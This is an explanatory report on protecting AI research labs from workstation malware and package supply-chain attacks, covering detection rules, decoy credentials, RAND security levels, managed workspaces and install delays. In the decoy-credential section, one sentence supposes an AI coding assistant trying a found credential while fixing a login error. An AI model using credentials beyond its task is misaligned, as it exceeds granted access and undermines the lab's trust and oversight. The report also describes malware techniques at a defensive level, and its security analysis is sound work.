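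Giving each researcher a separate identity, both on the machine and in the cloud, makes it possible to trace activity to a particular researcher's account. If the hub can't do that, it can record which user had which container and when. That record is less useful when all the containers share one outgoing network address, because the storage log then contains only that address.

Administrators need separate identities too. According to HPCwire (2023), MIT removed direct root access from the part of its system that controls the cluster. Administrators now use sudo, which runs individual commands with root privileges and keeps an audit trail.

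### How theft resembles research

Even with a complete record, a defender may not be able to tell whether an action was malicious. Attackers read credential files, compile programs and upload large files, but researchers also do these things every day.

| Event in the log | Ordinary explanation | Malicious explanation | What can help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python reads a model-hub token | A script downloads a private model | A stealer copies the token | Whether the same process also reads SSH and cloud keys |
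| The compiler builds a shared library | A package builds code for the GPU | Malware builds a component to hide itself | Whether the result goes into a project folder or a system folder |
| A machine uploads 500 MB to a model hub | A researcher shares a model | Malware sends out stolen files | Whether the upload appears in the lab's own hub account |
| A new program starts at every login | The researcher installed a file-synchronisation tool | Malware keeps its access | Whether she recognises the program |

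The last column usually requires information from two places, such as the machine and the hub, or the machine and its owner. A rule based on only one event will therefore produce many false alarms.

### Quasar Linux

Trend Micro's *Quasar Linux (QLNX)*, published in May 2026, describes a remote access trojan that targets software developers. A single command makes it collect SSH keys, browser data, shell history, and tokens for package registries, code hosts, cloud services and Kubernetes. It can read most of this data without administrator rights.

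If the trojan has administrator rights, it can also hide its files and processes, record passwords at login and clear system logs. It carries some of the components that do this as source code and builds them with the machine's own compiler so that they fit the local version of Linux. Removing the compiler would block this step, but many researchers need one to build GPU code.

Trend Micro reports that few security products detected the malware. Detection figures usually count the scanners that recognise a file, so they don't show how well software that monitors behaviour would have detected it. Trend Micro also argues that developers' machines attract attackers because not all of them have company-grade protection. Trend Micro sells such protection, but its argument fits research workstations well.

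*QLNX*, Masiero's report for the German technology site heise, notes that Trend Micro doesn't cite any specific cases of damage from Quasar Linux. Trend Micro points to the March attack on LiteLLM as an example of what stolen developer credentials make possible. That attack shows that the method works, but not that anyone has used Quasar Linux against a research lab.

To prepare for malware that hides, a lab can send a workstation's events to another machine as they happen. An intruder who later gains administrator rights on the workstation can clear the local logs, but not the copies. The lab can also compare the connections the workstation lists with those the network equipment records. If one is missing from the workstation's list, something on the workstation may be hiding it.

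### Stolen files in Hugging Face datasets

In April 2026, the software security company JFrog reported that a malicious JavaScript package was sending stolen data to Hugging Face. According to *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026), the package installed a trojan called MicrosoftSystem64. The attacker's server specified a target folder and supplied a Hugging Face token. The trojan then compressed the folder, uploaded it to a private dataset and notified the server when it had finished.

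The campaign continued after the package's removal from the npm registry. OX Security's *North Korean-Linked Threat Actor Targets Developers with New npm Infostealer RAT* describes another package, terminal-logger-utils, and three more that installed it as a dependency. The vulnerability database OSV (2026) published an entry on these packages on 20 May. According to ToolsLib's *Compromised npm Packages Abuse Hugging Face as Exfiltration Infrastructure*, Microsoft has warned of two other packages that delivered the same trojan.

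SafeDep's *Inside MicrosoftSystem64* (2026) gives the clearest view of the victims. The security company found a working Hugging Face token inside the trojan and used it on 28 May to examine the attacker's private datasets. The datasets contained 417 screenshots from two computers, one running Windows and the other Ubuntu Linux, and a 500 MB archive from the Windows computer. The archive held 1,097 credential files, including SSH keys and browser logins.

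Both victims were cryptocurrency traders, so the case isn't evidence that the attackers were targeting AI researchers. But the Linux user also ran Python scripts, and the trojan would have worked much the same way on a researcher's machine.

SafeDep describes the campaign as still active more than six weeks after its first report. The token was much newer, because it belonged to a new account that the attacker opened on 15 May, after Hugging Face disabled an earlier repository.

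The sources differ on who was responsible. OX Security and SafeDep connect the packages to North Korean campaigns, partly through reused account names. Satou, writing about a month earlier, found that public data alone wasn't enough to identify the operator. Satou also warned that the attacker had apparently planted a real executive's name in the repository's history.

SafeDep argues that using Hugging Face makes the theft hard to detect on the network, because the uploads are encrypted and go to a site that many organisations trust. A limit on upload size wouldn't help much in a machine-learning lab, since 500 MB is small compared with many model checkpoints. Blocking the site would stop the researchers' work.

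The rest of the trojan's traffic was easier to spot because the trojan kept an unencrypted connection to one fixed address, separate from Hugging Face, and sent a signal every 15 seconds. A rule that flags regular signals to an unfamiliar server might have caught the trojan without inspecting any uploads.

A lab can find the uploads themselves by comparing how much data each machine sends to the hub with the uploads recorded in the lab's hub account. If a workstation has sent 500 MB and the account shows no matching upload, somebody should ask the researcher what was sent. She may have uploaded a hobby project to her personal account, so the comparison works best if the lab keeps personal hub accounts off research machines. The comparison would also miss an attacker who used a stolen lab token to upload to the lab's own account.

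### Two hundred false alerts a day

Thefts are rare compared with legitimate uses of credentials, so even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose programs on a lab's 400 workstations read credential files 200,000 times a day, or 500 times per machine. If a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of these reads, it produces 200 false alerts a day. Checking them at three minutes each takes ten hours a day.

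Now suppose one theft happens every 100 days and the rule catches it 90% of the time. Over 100 days, the lab gets 20,000 false alerts and an average of 0.9 real ones, so about one alert in 22,000 is real. An analyst who has closed thousands of false alerts may well close the real one too.

Catching every theft would improve this only to about one in 20,000. Reducing false alerts makes a much larger difference. For example, a rule might alert only when one process reads a hub token, an SSH key and a cloud key within a minute. A training script rarely needs all three, whereas the stealers in the LiteLLM attacks collected many kinds of credentials at once.

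The table compares three rules over 100 days with one theft. The rates are illustrative, not measurements.

| What triggers the alert | False alerts | Chance of catching the theft | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual read of one credential file | 20,000 | 90% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| One process reads three kinds of credentials within a minute | 100 | 80% | About 1 in 126 |
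| Somebody tries to use a decoy credential | 1 | 50% | 1 in 3 |

The calculation treats every legitimate read as independent, but false alerts usually come in groups. One backup program might cause half of them, and an exception for that program would remove 100 alerts a day. The exception should identify the exact program file, because malware can copy the program's name.

### Decoy credentials

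A decoy credential is a key that gives access to nothing valuable and that no legitimate program should use. The lab might put a fake cloud key in a file where stealers usually look, then set the cloud service to raise an alert if anyone tries it. If each workstation has a different decoy, the alert also shows which machine the thief copied it from.

Alerting when a decoy credential is used produces far fewer false alarms than alerting when its file is read, because backup and search programs may read the file without trying to log in. False alarms can still occur if a researcher's tools pick up the decoy from the default profile, or if an AI coding assistant tries it while fixing a login error. Giving the decoy its own profile name prevents most of these accidents.

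A decoy Amazon key raises an alert only after the theft. When attackers poisoned LiteLLM for the second time, in October 2026, they were testing stolen Amazon keys within hours of the upload, and the Nx attacker was even faster. A decoy might have warned a LiteLLM victim at that point, but the thief could already have been using the victim's real keys.

Some thieves will never try the decoy key. One who wants cryptocurrency may ignore cloud keys, and a careful intruder may use only keys that the researcher's recent commands show to be real. A thief who works through the researcher's open browser session doesn't need a key. A lab therefore can't treat the lack of a decoy alert as evidence that its machines haven't been compromised.

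### Monitoring where tokens are used

Code hosts, model hubs and cloud services can log token use even when the researcher's workstation has no sensor. These logs can reveal a thief who copied a token weeks ago and now uses it from elsewhere.

Narrow tokens make these logs easier to interpret. If a token exists only to save checkpoints in one folder, an attempt to list every folder is suspicious, whereas the same request might be routine for a token with full access. A first login from an unfamiliar network is a weaker sign of compromise, because researchers travel and rent GPUs from new providers.

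Service logs have gaps too. Some services don't record downloads by default, and a thief who works through the researcher's own laptop connects from her usual IP address. The logs also help only if someone reads them, and nobody at Nx did.

A lab with few security staff could begin by monitoring the creation of new SSH keys, access tokens and authorised applications, which attackers use to keep their access. These events are rare enough to check individually. If each of 400 researchers creates four a year, the lab gets four or five notices a day, and it can automatically message each researcher to ask whether she made the change. The message should go to her phone, because an intruder with her browser session could read her email and confirm the change.

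## Why research work resists endpoint hardening

Hardening a researcher's workstation changes how she works much more than monitoring does, because the lab restricts which programs can run, who can change the system and where the machine can connect. Researchers often resist these restrictions, and many of their reasons are sound.

### What RAND's security levels ask for

RAND, an American research institute, has published two sets of security benchmarks for AI developers. RAND (2024) covers model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add measures that protect research methods. Both use five cumulative levels, so a lab at level 3 also does everything at levels 1 and 2. The table combines the main requirements for staff and their machines.

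| Level and attacker | Machines | Logins and permissions | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs | Endpoint detection on key machines | A second factor, usually a text message or app | Updates within two weeks |
| 2: professional opportunists | Disk encryption and central management; no weights on laptops | A hardware key for sensitive actions | Security updates within seven days; approved browser extensions only |
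| 3: criminal groups and insiders | No personal devices or USB drives; a compliance check before joining the network | Administrator rights for a specific task, then removed | Critical updates within two days; fixed, reviewed dependencies; a separate environment for cloning unknown code |
| 4: leading state-backed groups | Simplified systems such as Chromebooks; remote work only from approved places | Two people for the most sensitive methods | Only programs on a reviewed list; no cloud coding assistants |
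| 5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | Work on methods only inside secured premises | Government clearance or similar vetting | Formally verified system software for the most sensitive work |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden. Level 3 noticeably constrains daily work, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation operates. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review even at level 4, because they depend on so many other packages. The lab would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own.

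A lab can keep weights off laptops entirely, but it can't keep methods off them, so protecting methods restricts everyday work more. A lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

The benchmarks are based on expert judgement rather than trials. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the first report and consulted 20 for the second, only one of whom had expertise in AI research. The second report is therefore better evidence of what might stop an attacker than of what a research team can tolerate. In both projects, the experts disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity. In the first, they also agreed more on which measures belonged at each level than on which contributed most to security. A security team may therefore struggle to tell a researcher how much protection a particular inconvenient measure provides.

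### Where controls get in the way

Each control in the table addresses a real attack but also obstructs an ordinary research task.

| Control | Work it obstructs | Likely workaround | Risk the workaround creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program allow list | Running code compiled a minute ago | Exempting the whole project folder | Malware in that folder can run too |
| No administrator rights | Changing a GPU driver | Using a private or rented machine | The lab can't monitor the machine |
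| Outbound filtering | Downloading a model from a new site | Connecting through a phone | All traffic avoids the filter |
| Frequent logins | A job that runs for a week | Leaving a permanent key on the cluster | A thief can use the key for months |
| Delay on new packages | Testing a nightly build | Installing directly from GitHub | No registry can quarantine a bad version |
| Ban on cloud coding assistants | Writing and debugging code | Pasting code into a personal account | Code leaves the lab without a record |

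An allow list commonly recognises a program by its hash or its publisher's signature. Each time a researcher changes a line of GPU code and recompiles it, the result has a new hash and no signature, so 30 builds a day create 30 unknown programs. Meanwhile, the list has to include Python, which can run any script. A simple allow list could therefore block her own compiled code but let a poisoned Python package steal her keys.

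Driver changes are hard to schedule because the first attempt often fails. Under RAND's level 3, the researcher would get temporary administrator rights for a stated purpose. That works well if she gets them within minutes, but if each request takes a day, three attempts take most of a week.

Outbound filtering also inconveniences researchers and leaves gaps. It can block a dataset on a university's website while allowing uploads to Hugging Face, which the MicrosoftSystem64 trojan used to send out stolen files.

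RAND's security level 2 requires a hardware key for sensitive actions, with a new check if more than about a minute has passed since the last one. Unattended jobs can't touch a key, so the lab has to give them restricted credentials. If it doesn't, somebody will give them permanent credentials instead.

A seven-day delay makes nightly builds nearly useless, because by the time one becomes available, the project has published about seven newer ones. The delay can also conflict with the level 3 requirement that staff machines install critical updates within two days. Without quick exceptions, a researcher can't obey both rules.

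### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with employees of two large companies to explain why people break security rules they know about. It argues that an employee weighs the effort a rule demands against its benefits to her and the company, and that she will put only a limited amount of effort into security. As rules accumulate, she approaches that limit and starts to avoid some of them, including rules she would have accepted on their own.

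Suppose a researcher will tolerate ten minutes of security work a day. Logins take four minutes and package requests take five. If a new rule for copying files takes three more, she is two minutes over her limit. She'll probably drop whichever rule is easiest to avoid, which may not be the least useful one.

Minutes are only a rough measure, since an interruption in the middle of a difficult problem is more disruptive than the same interruption before lunch. But a lab can still make room for a useful control by removing a poor one, such as a rule that researchers change their passwords every few months. RAND includes this rule in its examples for level 2, but NIST's password guidance advises against regular changes unless there is evidence of a compromise.

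### When ignoring advice is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, went further in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that users often reject security advice rationally, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm it prevents. For example, he calculated that if users spent even a minute a day reading web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses.

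Herley's calculation doesn't apply directly to an AI lab, where one stolen key can cause a much larger loss than one stolen bank password. He was also writing about advice, which people can ignore, whereas under RAND's level 3, labs should enforce their rules in software wherever feasible. Enforcement keeps researchers from simply ignoring a rule, but those who find it unreasonable still have a reason to look for a way around it.

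Interviews with machine-learning practitioners suggest that lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. In *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"*, Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to learn why companies rarely defend their models against attacks such as manipulated inputs. The practitioners struggled to judge the risk, got little encouragement or training, and worked in organisations that put other goals first. Bieringer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners and found that they often confused attacks specific to machine learning with ordinary security problems.

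Both studies concern attacks on models rather than on laptops, so they are only indirect evidence about workstation controls. But the risk to workstations is probably hard to judge too, because a researcher notices a blocked installation immediately but may never have seen a theft.

A researcher may also doubt that a theft would matter much. In a VentureBeat article from the time of Anthropic's Claude 2, William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, argued that it was too late to worry about leaked weights because people already knew how to train models. His argument is weaker for a lab whose models are well ahead of the public ones, but a researcher who accepts it will see little benefit in any of these controls.

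### Talent, speed and other people's losses

Leading researchers can refuse rules that other employees have to accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A manager who insists on an unpopular control may prevent a theft without anyone noticing, but if a researcher leaves for a competitor over it, everyone will notice.

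Competition also affects the tools. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a co-author of both RAND reports, called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and attributed this partly to the rush to market. He said some widely used tools even have warnings in their documentation that they aren't meant for secure environments. A lab that waited for secure replacements would fall behind competitors that kept using the existing tools.

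Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, described the same tension to VentureBeat when the company had about 300 employees. He spent almost half his time protecting the file that held the model's weights, but also wanted researchers to feel that his team was helping them succeed.

Two former OpenAI researchers have described weak security at the company. William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo. The company disputed his description. Neither account shows that researchers' objections caused the weaknesses, and both concern a period before the company's later changes.

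A lab may also bear only part of the loss from a stolen model. If a thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the damage. RAND warns that one security team's judgement can have consequences far beyond its own organisation. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on security than is best for the public, even if every manager and researcher acts sensibly.

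### What 15 minutes a day costs

Suppose new controls take 15 minutes a day from each of a lab's 500 researchers. Over a year of 230 working days, the researchers lose 28,750 hours, worth about $8.6 million at $300 an hour. If a major theft would cost the lab $1 billion, the controls break even when they lower the yearly chance of such a theft by 0.86 percentage points, for example from 3% to 2.14%.

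The result depends heavily on the assumptions, all of which are illustrative.

| Time lost per researcher per day | Yearly cost | Break-even reduction, $1 billion loss | Break-even reduction, $100 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $2.9 million | 0.29 points | 2.9 points |
| 15 minutes | $8.6 million | 0.86 points | 8.6 points |
| 60 minutes | $34.5 million | 3.45 points | 34.5 points |

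Controls that take 15 minutes a day may be worthwhile for a lab with a billion dollars at stake. But the security team can't prove it, because nobody can measure a change of 0.86 percentage points in the chance of a rare event.

The trade-off is very different for the researcher, who loses 57.5 hours a year. If she owns 0.001% of the company, a $1 billion loss costs her $10,000, and reducing its likelihood by 0.86 percentage points is worth $86 a year to her, or $1.50 for each hour she loses. Her employer pays for those hours, so the main harm to her is slower research, which may affect her reputation and her next job.

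The calculation leaves out the cost of security staff and software, and the long delays that short interruptions can cause. If an expired login stops a job on 512 GPUs for eight hours, and each GPU costs $2 an hour, the lab wastes about $8,200 of computing time. That is the cost of 27 hours of a researcher's time, although she may need only a minute to log in again.

The break-even calculation also leaves out benefits. The same controls may prevent many smaller incidents that would each take days to clean up. If a theft would also cause $9 billion of damage to other people, the break-even point for society as a whole is only 0.086 percentage points.

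Workarounds can turn worthwhile controls into a net loss. Suppose the controls would lower the chance of a theft by 1.5 percentage points if everyone followed them, but a tenth of the researchers move their code to private laptops, which raises the chance by 0.9 points. The net reduction of 0.6 points is worth $6 million, which is less than the controls cost, even if the researchers who avoid them lose no time. The lab's records might also look better, because the riskiest work no longer happens on machines it monitors.

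### Organisations that kept working

Engineers can still work under strict controls. After the Operation Aurora attack, in which intruders stole trade secrets from Google and other companies, Google redesigned how its staff reached internal systems. Employees no longer needed a VPN, but they could use those systems only from devices that Google managed.

Google also developed Santa, a program that controls which software can run on a Mac. If an administrator marks a compiler as trusted, Santa permits the programs it produces on that machine, so engineers can run newly compiled code without asking for approval each time. Malware could misuse the trusted compiler, so this weakens protection somewhat, but much less than switching off the allow list would.

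In 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A small file can still get out, but copying the weights would take so long that the security team might notice. RAND suggests a similar limit at level 3, where an approved researcher could run any code on the weights but take out only 1 GB of results a month. Intruders who controlled 50 such accounts would need 20 months to copy a 1 TB model. A compressed copy might be a quarter of that size and take five months, so RAND recommends setting the limit with a wide margin.

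Google and Anthropic have continued to release products under these controls, which is good evidence that hardening doesn't make research impossible, but it doesn't show how much the controls slowed anyone down. Both companies can also afford large security teams. At level 3, RAND recommends at least two dozen security staff or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. A university group of 30 people can't hire that many, and its researchers would probably wait much longer for exceptions.

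The incidents of 2026 have given security teams better arguments for particular controls. PyPI removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework within two hours, so even a one-day delay on installing new releases would have blocked them. Labs can also phase controls in, as OpenAI has done with its new ones.

A lab can also reserve the strictest rules for the few people who need the most sensitive access. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined 50 employees with full access to the weights, each with a 98% chance of never stealing them. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one steals the weights is about 64%. With ten employees, it would be about 18%. The other 40 would lose direct access to the weights, but the lab could allow them more freedom on their own machines.

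## Managed workspaces and curated package mirrors

A lab can give researchers more freedom if an infected machine does less damage. A managed workspace is a remote machine where a researcher installs packages, runs strangers' code and launches experiments. The lab can monitor, delete and rebuild it. A curated mirror controls which package versions reach the workspace. Within these limits, the researcher can have administrator rights and compile any code, because their browser sessions and long-lived keys are not on that machine.

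### A day in a managed workspace

A workspace for one project might work like this:

1. The researcher logs in to the workspace platform from her laptop with a hardware key.
2. The platform starts a new virtual machine from a standard image and attaches the project's data disk, but not her home directory.
3. The platform gives the machine its own identity. When her code needs a private repository or a storage folder, the machine exchanges this identity for a token that works for an hour and only for this project.
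4. A proxy handles all outbound traffic. It allows connections to the lab's mirror, code host and storage, and blocks other addresses until somebody approves them.
5. In the evening, she pushes her code to the repository and the platform deletes the machine. The next morning, it builds a new one from the project's lock file.

If she installs a package there that contains a stealer like the one found in LiteLLM, the malware will find no SSH key, browser cookie or permanent cloud key. It can copy the current token, but the proxy blocks the connection to the attacker's server. Any startup file it plants on the machine disappears that evening.

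Malware can still send data out through an address that the proxy allows. The MicrosoftSystem64 trojan used Hugging Face. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes malware from June 2026 that received its instructions and sent out stolen secrets entirely through GitHub's API. A lab can reduce this risk by downloading models through an internal cache, so that workspaces don't have to contact Hugging Face.

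The data disk is another weak point. If the researcher keeps her Python environment there to save time, a malicious startup hook in it survives every rebuild. The disk should hold only data, and the platform should recreate the environment each time. Malware can also alter the code she pushes, so someone else should review her changes before they reach shared branches.

### Streaming the screen or connecting an editor

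The researcher can connect to the workspace in two ways. With screen streaming, her laptop receives only a picture of the remote desktop and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. With a local editor, such as VS Code over SSH, the editor window runs on the laptop and exchanges files and commands with the workspace. The table shows what an intruder on her laptop can do in each case.

| What the intruder wants | Screen streaming | Local editor |
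|---|---|---|
| To read code | Capture whatever is on the screen | Open any file she can open |
| To run commands | Imitate her keyboard and mouse during a session | Send them over the editor's connection |
| To copy many files | Scroll through them, or use the clipboard or file transfer if the lab allows it | Download them |
| To return from another machine | Steal her browser session, unless it is device-bound | Steal her SSH key or token, unless it is device-bound |

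If a screen shows 60 lines of 80 characters and the intruder captures one screen a second, copying a 20 MB code base takes about 70 minutes. The researcher might notice her files scrolling past during that time. The same copy takes two seconds over an editor connection at 10 MB a second. But a new training method may fit on one screen, so streaming protects large collections of files better than it protects methods.

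Streaming also protects the laptop better if the workspace is compromised. An intruder in the workspace can use VS Code's remote connection to run code on the laptop, but with streaming they would normally need to exploit a flaw in the viewing program.

Researchers will probably prefer the local editor because typing over a stream feels slow on a poor connection. A lab could require streaming only for projects with access to model weights and let researchers on other projects connect a local editor.

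### How a curated mirror works

The lab configures every installer to use the mirror as its only package index. When a researcher first requests a version, the mirror downloads the file, records its hash and holds the file until it reaches a minimum age, such as seven days. Meanwhile, scanners can check for startup files, hidden code and differences from the project's public source. The researcher's lock file then records the version and hash.

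The mirror should check that the version is still on the public registry before releasing the file, and keep checking afterwards, because PyPI doesn't formally notify mirrors when it removes malware. *IntelliRadar* (2024) found over 1,000 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) explains that some mirroring methods, including the tool Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. A badly run mirror can therefore keep serving malware that PyPI deleted long ago.

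A lab without a mirror can set a delay in the installer instead. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), pip, uv and Poetry now support this. Conda doesn't, although Mamba, a compatible replacement, has added a similar option. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* points out that a single "pip install" outside the project bypasses a delay set in the project's own configuration. Setting the delay in pip's global configuration prevents this.

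Installer delays can also fail without warning. Schneider notes that pip's delay depends on upload times, so it has no effect behind a mirror that omits them. The JavaScript package manager pnpm waits one day by default before installing a new version, but *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains that it still installs a version newer than that if no older one fits the request. The delay is strict only when the user sets it explicitly.

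A mirror could also check how each release was published. Some releases carry provenance, a signed record of the build system that produced them, and pnpm can refuse a version with weaker evidence than an earlier version had. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 41 malicious releases published with stolen credentials, and it flagged 17. It also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. A single genuine security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of those 16 blocks.

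Urgent fixes need a way around the delay. Schneider recommends that the security team approve each exception, record the reason, review the changes and check the release again once the normal delay would have ended. The exception should cover only one version. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a user who exempted all versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, from pnpm's provenance rule to get the genuine version 0.30.3 would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4. The team should also confirm the vulnerability from an independent advisory, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as a critical fix.

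### The two OpenAI devices without the delay

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of axios. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attack affected material OpenAI used to sign its macOS applications. OpenAI then moved faster to introduce several controls, including a delay before newly released packages can be installed and software that checks the provenance of new packages.

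The rollout was still under way on 11 May, when malicious TanStack packages infected two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the new settings would have prevented the download, but neither device had them yet. The malware reached some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could access, and the attacker copied a limited amount of credential material from those repositories.

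OpenAI isolated the affected systems, ended user sessions, replaced the credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted code deployment. The repositories also held certificates for signing its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android applications. A thief with the signing keys might have been able to pass off malware as a genuine OpenAI application.

OpenAI therefore re-signed its applications and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. It didn't revoke the old macOS certificate immediately because this could have stopped genuine applications from opening. Meanwhile, it worked to block new notarisations of anything signed with that certificate. Notarisation is an approval from Apple that macOS checks for by default.

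OpenAI found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no evidence that anyone had compromised user data, production systems or intellectual property. An outside forensics company helped with the investigation, but OpenAI published these findings only two days after the attack, when the attackers might not yet have used all the credentials.

The provenance check would probably not have stopped the download, because the attacker published the packages through TanStack's genuine trusted-publisher identity, according to *CVE-2026-45321* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The delay would have worked because it doesn't depend on who published the release.

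A package mirror could have protected the lab's machines sooner, because a delay on new releases set on one server applies to every machine that installs through it. The lab would also have had to block direct access to the public registry, including from laptops at home. Storing the signing keys in a hardware security module instead of a repository would have left no key file to copy.

### The delay against recent attacks

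Most of the poisoned releases of 2026 were online for minutes or hours. A one-day delay on new releases would have stopped all four in the table if it had applied to editor extensions as well as packages.

| Malicious release | How long it was available | Who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | About 40 minutes | A user whose computer crashed |
| xinference, a tool for serving AI models, April | Until a few hours after the first report | A user |
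| TanStack, May | A few hours | A security company's researcher, within 20 minutes |
| Nx Console, May | At most 36 minutes | A maintainer who received a routine email |

Schneider also cites malicious releases of axios, which were online for hours, and of Microsoft's durabletask, which were online for about two hours. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026, involving 41 malicious releases that stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay on new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

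A delay doesn't help when attackers change something that already exists, as they did with Trivy's version tags. In June 2026, attackers similarly moved 23 tags of a tool for publishing releases. Pinning such tools to a commit hash helps, but Schneider warns that an automatic update made after the attack can replace a safe hash with the malicious one. A delay on Python packages also wouldn't have stopped the poisoned LiteLLM container images in October, since Docker doesn't download images through pip.

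VS Code has also begun to delay automatic extension updates, but only by two hours by default. That would have been long enough to protect Nx Console users, but not users of the tampered Claude Code extension, which stayed in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. The delay does not apply to trusted publishers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, although attackers have published malicious versions of Microsoft packages.

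### Malware that outlasts the delay

The record of known attacks probably makes delays look more effective than they are. Santos-Grueiro took the 12 incidents from public accounts, so they exclude undiscovered attacks. If another ten malicious releases stayed hidden for months for every 41 known ones, a seven-day delay would stop 40 of 51, or 78%, instead of 98%.

Older research shows that malware can stay online much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) searched the registries and found 339 previously unknown malicious packages, a fifth of which had been online for over 400 days.

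These figures are consistent with the short times in 2026. Many malicious packages are new packages that imitate the name of a popular one, and few people look at them. A poisoned release of a popular package attracts attention sooner, and registries may also have become faster at removing malware. But an attacker who knows that labs wait seven days can write malware that stays inactive for eight days. The delay then helps only if somebody finds the malicious code by reading it.

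Sonatype makes a similar criticism in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, arguing that delays can "buy time" but "cannot create trust". It recommends, and sells, a filter that quarantines suspicious releases until they pass checks. The two methods work well together because the delay gives scanners time to examine a release.

Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic dependency updates, lets security updates skip the delay. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay for a package if the installed version has a security advisory. These exceptions depend on a published advisory, so a fix that a maintainer releases without one still has to wait.

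### Who installs first

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who delay installing new releases rely on others to install them first and get hacked. If everyone waited seven days, a malicious release that only victims could detect would go undetected until then and infect everyone at once.

People other than victims sometimes discover malicious releases. According to TanStack's postmortem, a researcher at the security company StepSecurity found the malicious TanStack packages. The Nx maintainer noticed an unexpected release. Security companies can examine new releases without running them on machines that hold real credentials. But *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* found that many detection tools performed poorly, and the person who exposed LiteLLM's March malware was a victim. Security companies publicise their own discoveries, so the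 public record may overstate how often scanners find malware first.

A lab can do some of this testing itself. During the delay, it could install each requested version on an isolated machine with decoy credentials, record what the package tries to read and contact, and report anything suspicious to the registry.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that the registries themselves hold every release in an upload queue while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they move from its unstable version to its testing version. A registry queue would protect people who have never configured a delay and give maintainers time to notice a release they didn't make. The registry would need staff to release urgent fixes early.

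### PyPI's 14-day rule

PyPI hasn't introduced such a queue, but since July 2026 it has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. A release can contain several files, such as wheels for different versions of Python, and maintainers could previously add one years later. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious wheel to a version that labs had trusted for years. Pinning the version number wouldn't have stopped the new wheel from being installed, but checking it against the hashes in a lock file would have.

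In *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), PyPI says it knows of no attacker who had used this method. Attacks on the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages restarted the discussion that led to the rule. The main objection was that projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python. PyPI found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release.

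A wider count in the forum discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found 1,295 projects that had added any file that late since the start of 2025. The rule would affect two or three projects a day until maintainers got used to publishing a new version instead. Some maintainers reported that the rule broke their automated tests on TestPyPI, PyPI's practice site.

Under the rule, an attacker can still add a malicious file to a ten-day-old release. A lab's mirror with a seven-day delay would accept that file immediately if it measured the age of the release, so it should measure the age of each file instead. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because it hasn't formally defined when a release is closed.

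### Adoption, cost and satisfaction

Few projects chose a delay when it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) set a delay, most often seven days. Of the 75 that did so purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checker, so such warnings seem to encourage projects to set a delay.

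None of the 135 had dropped the delay completely by the end of the study. This suggests that the delay was tolerable, but many had adopted it only in March or April and had little time to change their minds. The delay also applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer can still install a new version by hand, which a mirror with the same delay would prevent.

Dependabot now applies a three-day delay by default. According to GitHub, quoted in SecurityWeek, three days is longer than most of these attacks last but doesn't hold updates back more than necessary. Adoption figures will be a weaker measure of developers' preferences from now on, because projects get the delay without choosing it.

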